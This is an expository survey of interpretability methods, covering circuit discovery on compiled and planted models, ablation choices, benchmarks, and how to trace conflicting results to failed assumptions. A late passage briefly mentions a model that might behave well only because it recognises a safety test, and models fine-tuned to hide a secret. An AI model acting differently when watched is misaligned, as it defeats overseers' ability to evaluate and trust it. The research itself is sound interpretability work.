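*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLPs, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads. Tracr stores each variable in its own dimensions of the residual stream.

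One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has two steps:

1. Set a variable called is_x to 1 at every "x" and to 0 everywhere else.
2. At each position, average is_x over that position and all earlier ones.

For the input "x a c x", the compiled model computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x, computed by an MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
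| Positions the attention head averages over | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, including each token's position, and the other two hold is_x and the output. The model has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. Three edges clearly belong to the circuit: from the input to the MLP, from the MLP to the attention head, and from the head to the output. The edge from the input directly to the head belongs only under some definitions of a circuit.

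### Two true circuits for one program

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this model and on another Tracr model that reverses a sequence. They also tested two gradient-based methods: subnetwork probing (SP), which learns a mask, and head importance scoring (HISP), which estimates the effect of ablating each component. None of the three methods fully recovered the circuits.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the reference circuits were partly at fault. Conmy and colleagues had included every edge that the model needs under zero ablation, but their algorithms searched with resampling ablation or an approximation of it.

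The edge from the input to the head shows why this matters. The head uses it only to get each token's position, which determines which tokens it averages over. Zeroing the edge removes the positions, so all attention scores become equal and the head averages over the entire text. In the version that Lindner and colleagues describe, where heads can also see later tokens, the output for "x a c x" would be 2/5 everywhere, because the model adds a start marker that brings the number of positions to five.

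Resampling the edge from another text, such as "a x x c", doesn't change the output, because the third position is encoded the same way in every text and the head still averages over the right tokens. This edge is therefore in the circuit found by zero ablation but not in the one found by resampling. Both circuits are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

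When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly in both models. They had also changed SP and HISP to score edges instead of nodes. The node versions kept every edge between two important nodes, including any the model didn't need. In the program above, the input and the head are both important, so a node-based search would keep the edge between them even under resampling. ACDC already scored edges, so its improvement came from the new definition alone.

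Perfect scores on two tiny models show that a method can appear to fail because researchers tested it against the answer to a different question. They do not show that the algorithms work well in general.

### Published circuits under other ablations

The same problem affects circuits in language models. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated nodes or edges, what they replaced the activations with, and whether they treated token positions separately.

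The original study of the IOI circuit replaced nodes outside the circuit with averages and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. But the circuit was specified as a set of edges at particular token positions, and when Miller and colleagues ablated everything except those edges, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they ablated at all token positions, and node ablation also gave lower scores with resampling than with averaging. Some other combinations gave results below 0%.

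A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.1, or about 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. The original study averaged first. Calculating the percentages first gives substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and individual prompts can reach tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it doesn't behave like the model on many prompts.

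For a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, resampling lowered the accuracy to 0%. This is below the 33% expected from guessing among the three sports because the replacement activations came from athletes who play a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to identify a complete circuit.

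Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, with a replacement value that depends on the purpose of the test. For the IOI circuit, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the question is how GPT-2 chooses between the names once it is going to output one.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

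Unlike trained models, Tracr's models have mostly zero weights, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary networks to implement known programs. They used interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. They copied a variable's value from the program's run on one input into its run on another, did the same with the matching component of the network, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's.

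This does not stop the rest of the network from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does so correctly, but two other components add x and −x. These two terms cancel, so the output is right, and swapping the assigned component has the predicted effect. But replacing the x term with its value from another input, x′, changes the output by x′ − x. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for such changes, so that components outside the circuit cannot affect the output when swapped individually.

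InterpBench contains 86 of these models. Most implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. In the 16 main models, resampling a component outside the circuit had almost no effect, but zeroing it sometimes changed the output. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs.

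The planted circuits can also fail a standard faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy, but the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens had no outputs within 0.05 of the right value. Replacing so much at once may push activations out of their normal range, and the researchers had trained the 16 models with only one outside component swapped at a time. For later models, they swapped a random half of the outside components at once, partly to prevent backup components from developing.

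### Rankings on planted and ordinary models

Gupta and colleagues scored each algorithm by its AUROC for distinguishing edges in the circuit from other edges. ACDC did best on the 16 main models, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). An edge-based version of SP was a close third, and plain EAP did worst. Earlier tests on a few tasks had found no clear difference between ACDC and node-based SP, but on these models ACDC was clearly better.

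Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested algorithms on another planted IOI circuit as well as on ordinary language models. Since nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, they measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over a range of circuit sizes:

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance from full faithfulness (lower is better) |
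|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching was the best of these methods on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5. A score of 0.28 means that exact patching usually ranked edges outside the circuit above those inside it, so the cause was probably systematic rather than noise.

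The results for EAP also illustrate Miller and colleagues' point. EAP did much worse on GPT-2 with mean ablation than with patching, but the benchmark also evaluated the circuits by patching. On the planted circuit, where the evaluation compares edges directly, EAP did slightly better with mean ablation.

Methods also rank differently on different planted models. Plain EAP was clearly worse than EAP-IG on InterpBench, but slightly better than one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit in MIB. MIB has only one such circuit, so small differences in AUROC there are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

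Newer methods have improved the scores on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. One team averaged the scores of several algorithms. Another resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose effect changed sign. No team clearly won, because the ranking depended on the measure.

One measure was the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, with no penalty for exceeding 1. The averaging method scored 2.43 on GPT-2, so on average its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding components that help with a task, but they don't describe the model closely. The results include no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit, so they don't show whether these methods find the right edges more often.

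### Testing DAS, dictionary features and neurons

MIB also compares ways of finding a variable inside an activation. For this comparison, the researchers proposed an algorithm that an ordinary model might use, instead of planting the variables themselves, and tested whether swapping part of an activation had the effect the algorithm predicts.

For addition, the proposed variable is the carry from the units to the tens. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the first answer from 42 to 32.

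The table shows the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers:

| What researchers swap | City's continent (Gemma 2) | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Gemma 2) | Carried 1 (Llama 3.1) | Carried 1 (Gemma 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 | 47 | 33 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 51 | 38 | 32 |
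| The whole activation | 48 | 44 | 35 | 29 |

"Neurons" here are single entries of the activation. Mueller and colleagues selected neurons and SAE features with a mask trained on the results of swaps. DAS also learns its directions from these results, so its lead is unsurprising. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer, because the mask selects from a fixed set in both cases. SAE features were generally no better than neurons.

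The results for the carried 1 in Gemma are at chance. The model may not compute a carry, or it may represent the carry in a form that none of these methods can isolate. Without a planted variable, the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

The competition entries included two nonlinear extensions of DAS. They raised the score for a city's continent in Llama from 75 to 83 and 84, but the one tested on the carried 1 did not improve the score there. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods can find variables that are not in the model, much as a powerful probe can compute a property itself. A pair of planted models, one with the variable and one without, would be a good test of this.

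InterpBench is not yet suited to testing SAEs. Its models assign variables to whole components rather than to directions within them, and each model performs only one task, so it has too few features for a meaningful test. Gupta and colleagues propose assigning variables to directions and training each model on several tasks. Researchers can already test SAEs on artificial activations with known directions, but no network computes anything with those activations.

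### Whether the results carry over to trained models

Critics object that methods may succeed on compiled models only because these models are so tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than their programs need. Makou and colleagues also mention the concern that results on synthetic models may not transfer to trained ones.

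Making a compiled model more realistic can change its circuit. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual streams of their models. The model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It seemed to encode each number's target position as a single value instead of in a separate dimension for each position. The original program no longer described the model exactly.

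The training method behind InterpBench is a better reply, because it enforces the planted circuit while gradient descent sets the weights. Gupta and colleagues compared their models with ordinary trained ones by removing the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The resulting accuracies correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models, and the weights were also distributed much more like those of ordinary models. However, models trained without the second penalty scored slightly better on both tests, even though components outside their circuits affected the output, so the tests measure resemblance to trained models rather than whether the planted circuit is correct.

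Training can also give these models unusual properties. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they trained each model until every swap gave the right result. This may explain why plain EAP, which depends on gradients at a single point, did so badly.

It also weakens another defence of planted models. Lindner and colleagues regard them as a minimum test for a method, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on the largest language models. But if EAP failed because the gradients were unusually small, it could still work on models where they are not. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. Failure on a planted circuit is therefore worth investigating, but it is not enough reason to reject a method.

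Success shows that the method can find a circuit of that kind under the stated ablation, but not that it can find one among the many overlapping mechanisms of a language model. A method can also find the right edges without identifying what each component does, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test explanations of each component's role.

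Planted circuits are most useful for resolving disputes about a method's errors. If two algorithms return different edges from the same planted model, researchers can check each edge against the program, provided they first agree on the ablation that defines the circuit. Planted models have a ground truth only because researchers put it there, so they cannot show whether an ordinary model has a single true circuit for a task. Barez and colleagues list whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth as an open question.

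## Tracing a disagreement to the assumption that failed

An ordinary model has no planted circuit to settle a conflict, so researchers have to work out which of the assumptions behind the answers is wrong. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Match the model, layer, inputs and variable. This includes the version of the model, the token position and the measure of the output. If the conflict disappears, the two results answered different questions.
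2. Repeat both measurements with new random seeds and new data.
3. Change one assumption at a time, after writing down what should happen if that assumption is at fault.

For the second step, it helps to know the usual size of a chance correlation. The formulas of Emneby and colleagues imply that the correlation between a property and an unrelated direction is typically about 1/√n with n examples, or 0.011 for the 8,000 people in their Llama experiment. A correlation of that size is probably noise if it does not reappear on new prompts, and even if it does, the network may not use the direction.

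The third step can give ambiguous results. If two assumptions have failed, correcting only one may not resolve the conflict. Either of two different changes may also resolve it, as in Othello, where probes for disc colour worked when given a hidden layer, and linear probes worked when the labels were changed.

| What went wrong | Pattern of results | Test that isolates it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
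| Wrong variable | A linear probe fails with one set of labels and succeeds with a related set | Re-express the variable and refit the same probe | Disc colours in Othello |
| Wrong functional form | Only nonlinear probes succeed, however the variable is expressed | Compare both types of probe on trained and untrained networks, then edit with the nonlinear one | Possibly grammatical number in BERT's early layers |
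| Unused but correlated information | A probe is accurate, but edits along its direction do not change the output | Refit the probe with a range of penalties and compare the edits | Birth years in Llama-2 |
| Information lost in reconstruction | A probe works on the activation but not on the SAE's version of it | Train the same probe on the reconstruction | Harmful intent in Gemma 2 |
| Abnormal state caused by an edit | Patching one direction has an effect that patching the whole activation lacks | Keep later units within their normal range and repeat the patch | Name positions in GPT-2's MLP |
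| Compensation by later layers | A component has a large direct effect but a small ablation effect | Vary the strength of the edit and measure how later components respond | Attention layers in Chinchilla |
| Failed linear estimate | Attribution patching and exact patching differ in size or sign | Run exact patches on a sample | The robot model π0.5 |
| More than one valid circuit | Two faithful circuits share few edges | Test both on new inputs, and each with the other removed | The name task in GPT-2 |

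### Tests that need some care

When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, probing the reconstruction shows whether the information is gone or spread over several features. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0), and the dictionary contains the items (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995). If each has a strength of 5, they add up to (1, 0), although each is 84 degrees away from it. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single direction perfectly, including pairs of SAEs whose active items are almost perpendicular to each other. A probe would find the concept in the reconstruction from any of these SAEs.

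If the information is gone, researchers can retrain the SAE with a different sparsity setting, but reconstruction error is an unreliable way to choose it. In a toy model with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs with too few active features mixed concepts, yet reconstructed the activations better than an SAE with the true features.

To detect an abnormal state, Liu and Chen record each later neuron's range in normal runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patch while keeping every neuron within its range, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears. When individual neurons had left their range, this measure identified patching successes that relied on planted pathways, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

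It helps to patch a control position as well. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patching one token position in Gemma 3 restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence. Patching the next position restored none, although the activations there were just as similar to normal ones. General damage to the model would probably have affected both positions.

A single ablation cannot distinguish a backup from a component that always opposes the ablated one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore sets a neuron to a series of values between its activations on a true statement and on a matching false one:

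a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

Here m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the false one minus the true one. For the true statement, λ = 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, λ = 0 removes the difference between the statements, and λ = −1 swaps them. If the activation is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, then a(λ) = 2 + λ, and setting the neuron to zero means λ = −2. Zero ablation would then more than reverse the signal instead of removing it, which is one way two kinds of ablation can disagree.

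A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a component that always opposes the neuron should respond in proportion to the signal. In four language models, 68 of 81 later units responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The paper selected units linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these fractions may not hold for other units.

For attribution patching, the sample of exact patches should include components with small estimates, because the gradient may have missed a large effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses the sample to correct the remaining estimates. For example, if the exact effects of three components exceed their estimates by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the method adds the median, 0.2, to every unchecked estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26%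 compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

Competing circuits may still have equal scores after further tests. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only one of them also did best on tests of the rest of the network, which measured whether the rest could restore the behaviour by itself and whether corrupting it destroyed the behaviour. But versions of this circuit with different edges all had the same scores.

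### A hypothetical case

Suppose a model answers customer emails, and researchers want to know whether it uses the customer's anger to decide whether to apologise. All the numbers here are invented. A linear probe at layer 12 detects anger with 93% accuracy, while the best SAE feature is only 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Thanks" is 3.0 higher for angry emails than for calm ones. But attribution patching estimates that swapping the activations' component along the probe's direction between angry and calm emails changes this logit difference by only 0.2.

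The researchers notice that the probe read the last token of the email, while the patch was at the last token of the prompt. They repeat the patch at the right position, with little change. New emails and new random seeds also give similar results. They then test the assumptions:

| Test | Invented result | Result that would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch along the probe's direction | 0.3 | About 2: the linear estimate failed |
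| Patch of the whole activation | 2.4 | About 0.3: the model does not use this position, or later layers compensate |
| Probe with a weight penalty | 91% accuracy, patch effect 1.9 | No effect at any penalty: wrong variable or functional form |
| Same penalised probe for "demands a refund" | Patch effect 0.5 | Well above 1.9: wrong variable |
| Nonlinear probe | 94% accuracy | 99%, with no such gain on an untrained network: wrong functional form |
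| Penalised patch with later units in their normal range | 1.8 | About 0.3: abnormal state |
| Penalised patch with later layers held fixed | 1.7 | Far above 1.9: compensation |
| Penalised patch at all positions | 2.2 | Close to 3.0: a second route carries the same information |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 90% accuracy | About 60%: information lost in reconstruction |

The conflict has two causes. The original probe relied on directions that correlate with anger but barely affect the reply, and adding a penalty corrected this. The SAE preserved the information but spread it across several features. A probe on eight features, with labels such as "insults" and "threats to cancel", is 89% accurate. The two causes needed separate fixes, because correcting the probe would not have produced the missing single feature and retraining the SAE would not have strengthened the patch.

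Because the researchers chose the penalty that gave the largest effect, they still need to repeat the patch on new emails.

### Which assumption to give up

A prediction depends on a hypothesis H together with a number of auxiliary assumptions:

H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ ⇒ P

If the prediction P is false, at least one of the premises is false, but logic does not determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. *Physics and science* (2020) illustrates it with the orbit of Uranus, which did not match predictions based on Newton's law of gravity and the seven known planets. Astronomers kept the law, calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and found Neptune. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, but there was none, and the law turned out to be wrong. Changing an auxiliary assumption is reasonable if it leads to a new, testable prediction.

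In the invented case, someone determined to defend the original patching result could keep it and blame the penalty, the prompts or the output measure. A table of eight causes also cannot be complete. A bug in the code, for instance, would not fit any of the rows, and *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) points out that researchers can never be sure they have thought of every auxiliary assumption.

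According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson tested each auxiliary assumption separately under several conditions and used the same assumptions for the rival hypotheses. Interpretability researchers can similarly test an SAE on artificial activations with known directions, or compare two circuits under the same ablation.

The greater danger is that researchers keep adjusting assumptions until the results agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) extends DAS by replacing its rotation with an arbitrary reversible function, and proves that under fairly weak conditions, any network then matches any algorithm. In experiments, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the name task on 100% of interventions, although they could not perform the task. A researcher who responded to a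 failed linear search by allowing increasingly flexible functions would eventually get agreement, whatever the model computes.

This does not rule out nonlinear methods. Sutter and colleagues also found that models needed simpler functions for a perfect match as training progressed, so an untrained network is as useful a control here as it is for probes. Reporting the adjustments that failed also helps, because ten independent attempts that each have a 10% chance of removing a conflict by luck will succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

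Two explanations may both pass these checks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation system that might rely on gender directly or use professions as a proxy for it. To learn which explanation should guide a correction, researchers have to test the system on new kinds of input for which the two explanations give different predictions.

### Stating assumptions before a conflict arises

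A failed assumption is easier to find if the researchers listed their assumptions. In their May 2026 position paper, Lin and Liu propose that researchers say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they support it. Researchers would then number their assumptions in the paper, give the evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

Lin and Liu borrow the norm of stating the assumptions behind causal claims from econometrics, where it is routine. For the published GPT-2 circuit for names, these assumptions would include that no other pathway performs the task and that patching does not activate a parallel one. Lin and Liu object to papers that report a good score, such as a high success rate for DAS, instead of stating such assumptions.

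They also answer three objections:

- **Interpretability is engineering, not causal science.** Authors who hold this view can describe their results without causal language, and the rule would not apply to them.
- **Formal requirements are premature.** The proposal does not prescribe a causal theory. It only asks for the assumptions that an experiment already needs.
- **The new sections could become boilerplate.** Reviewers should distinguish real tests from empty checklists.

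The last answer is the weakest. In the follow-up audit of 30 papers, the two coders often disagreed about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but reviewers might find the rule just as hard to apply.

The framework that Joshi and colleagues published in February 2026 is more specific about what evidence a claim needs. It uses three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

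| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activation predict refusal? | A probe |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Patching or steering |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular prompt have led to a refusal if the activation had been different? | An intervention plus a model of what stays fixed |

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Even when the evidence is at the right level, several explanations may fit it, and researchers can then claim only what those explanations have in common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use by convention without meaning anything causal.

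One objection to the framework is that researchers should choose practical tasks and judge methods by their success. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. They also accept that different uses require different guarantees, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. For example, a classifier requires far less certainty about the model's own variables than an edit to a single fact does.

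The top level also raises the question of when patching a neural network gives a true counterfactual answer, which Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt and change only one activation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats such runs as a complete causal model. The second run is easy, and the harder part is probably showing that the edited activation corresponds to the concept in the claim.

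### A check outside the methods

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps predict what the model will do. In the email example, they could remove the insults from an angry email but keep the refund demand, and see whether the model still apologises. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of such edits to evaluate interpretability tools.

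An AI agent searched for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of values returned by randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers instead of 26.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Claude always had the original conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: an SAE with labelled features, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about activations, or a "natural-language autoencoder" that describes them in words.

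None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004 across the settings tested, and every confidence interval included zero. The results were similar for a second target model and with two other models making the predictions.

The tools affected individual predictions, but misleading output offset the useful hints. Their output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the conversation, but rarely connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the tools provided associations when the question was about interventions.

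The test did not cover patching or steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions could have been. The three tools had all helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a secret or an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning leaves conspicuous content in the activations that does not appear in the conversation, while the causes of ordinary behaviour are already in the prompt.

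Sam Marks, a co-author, regards the result as evidence against the tools' usefulness and reliability, but not as a test of the best case for them. In the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, which summarises the work, he argues that interpretability is most likely to help where experiments with prompts are impractical. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it recognised a safety test, and it is hard to write a realistic test in which it could cause serious harm. But in such cases researchers also have no easy way to check whether the tool is right.

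## Whether disagreement tells more than agreement

Failed colour probes led researchers to a better description of the board inside Othello-GPT, and edits that did nothing in Llama-2 exposed a weakness of regression without a penalty on large weights. Such cases make it tempting to conclude that researchers learn more when their methods disagree than when they agree. The reasoning goes like this:

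1. If all the assumptions behind two methods hold, the methods agree.
2. Two methods can also agree when an assumption is false, because they share an error.
3. Disagreement therefore proves that an assumption is false, while agreement does not prove that any assumption is true.
4. So researchers learn more from disagreement.

### The steps of the argument

The first step holds only if both methods test for the same thing, and linear and nonlinear probes do not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. These results conflict only if we assume the structure is linear.

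The first step also ignores chance. Suppose two methods answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

so they disagree in 18% of cases even if everything researchers assume about them is true. In practice, a disagreement makes it more likely that an assumption is false but rarely proves it.

The second step is well supported. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, recount how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s came to believe in the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved in several ways, and in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artifacts, partly because of new preservation methods.

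Interpretability methods can share errors too. In Anthropic's bioweapons study, academic formatting instructions caused errors in both types of classifier, and a third trained on the same data might well have made the same mistake. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption is a problem only if it is doubtful. Two methods can safely rely on the same well-tested theory, but not on the same questionable labels.

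The third step overstates the contrast, because agreement can also count against the possibility that the results are unrelated. For example, the 26-degree angle that Emneby and colleagues found between the ridge and DAS directions in Llama-2 is far too small to be a coincidence.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps are correct. Proof that one of ten assumptions is false may be less useful than strong evidence for the claim under study, depending on what researchers want to learn about. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga makes a similar distinction in his review of Robert Hudson's book *Seeing Things* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He writes that evidence fitting a hypothesis can increase confidence in the hypothesis, in the background assumptions about the methods, or in both.

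### Learning about the model

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model uses a certain piece of information, and they start with a probability of 0.5. They have two methods. Each gives a positive result 90% of the time if the model uses the information and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If the errors are independent, the probability after two positive results is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90

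After one positive and one negative result, it is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

If the errors are fully shared, the second method always repeats the first, so its result adds nothing:

| Results | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.30 | Cannot occur |
| Two negative | 0.02 | 0.13 |

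Two positive results raise the probability by 0.40, or by 0.25 if the errors are fully shared, while a split lowers it by 0.20. With these numbers, researchers learn more about the model from agreement than from a split.

Disagreement can seem more informative than agreement because results usually arrive one at a time. After one positive result, the probability is 0.75. A second positive result would raise it by 0.15, while a negative one would lower it by 0.45. But the larger change is less likely, because the second result is three times as likely to be positive as negative.

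Multiplying the rates, as in 0.9 × 0.9, is valid only if the two results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Stegenga and Menon show that methods based on different materials or theories don't automatically meet this condition. Without it, two results that each support a hypothesis can together count against it.

Two ablation results can each support a hypothesis but together refute it. Suppose the hypothesis is that exactly one of two attention heads carries a name, and nobody knows which. The alternative is that neither does, but 30% of prompts are so fragile that ablating any head ruins the answer. Ablating a given head then has an effect with probability 0.5 under the hypothesis and 0.3 under the alternative. Seeing an effect from one head therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. But if ablating the other head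 on the same prompt also has an effect, the hypothesis must be false.

### Learning about the assumptions

Researchers can also ask whether the assumptions behind their methods hold. Wimsatt (1981) notes in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that if each of m steps in an argument fails independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Four independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold would therefore all hold with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

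Suppose, then, that the assumptions all hold with probability 0.8. If they do, the methods agree 95% of the time, and if they don't, 50% of the time. The probability that the assumptions hold becomes

after disagreement: (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 0.29

after agreement: (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.76 / 0.86 ≈ 0.88

Disagreement lowers the probability by 0.51, while agreement raises it by only 0.08. Here a disagreement is much more informative than an agreement when it happens, but it happens only 14% of the time. Weighted by how often they occur, the two changes are equal:

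0.14 × 0.514 ≈ 0.86 × 0.084 ≈ 0.072

They balance for any choice of numbers. If researchers expected a comparison to lower their confidence on average, they should already have lowered it.

A large change in probability also doesn't always make researchers more certain. When they move from 0.8 to 0.29, they become less certain whether the assumptions hold, because 0.29 is closer to an even chance.

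Disagreement has this large effect only because researchers expected agreement. If the methods agreed 60% of the time when the assumptions held, a disagreement would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.76. When researchers expect disagreement, agreement is the more informative result. For example, no dictionary feature passed Li's ablation test when the second SAE had random directions, so a pass with a trained SAE is good evidence that the feature is reproducible.

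### Conflicts that a further test can resolve

A disagreement is more useful if researchers can find out what caused it. Suppose that at most one of the four assumptions is false, and that each has a 5% chance of being false. After a disagreement, the chance that one of them is false rises to 71%, but the chance that any particular assumption is false is still only about 18%.

Suppose a further test of one assumption gives a warning 90% of the time if the assumption is false and 5% of the time if it is true. After the disagreement, a warning raises the chance that this assumption is false from 18% to 80%. Without the disagreement, the same warning would raise it only from 5% to 49%. The 80% figure assumes that the disagreement and the warning are independent once we know which assumption, if any, is false.

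Geology offers a well-documented example. Bokulich, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Consilience in Radiometric Measures of Geologic Time*, describes how geologists used two radioactive clocks to date a mass extinction at the end of the Permian period and the start of the Siberian eruptions that may have caused it. A comparison from 1998 gives these dates, in millions of years ago:

| Method | Extinction | Start of eruptions |
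|---|---|---|
| Argon-argon | 250.0 ± 0.2 | 250.0 ± 0.3 |
| Uranium-lead | 251.4 ± 0.3 | 251.3 ± 0.2 |

Both methods indicated that the two events happened at about the same time, but the methods disagreed on when by more than a million years, several times their margins of error. Geologists attributed most of the gap to an error in the assumed decay rate of potassium, which they later revised. More argon-argon dates would not have revealed this error, because it affects all of them.

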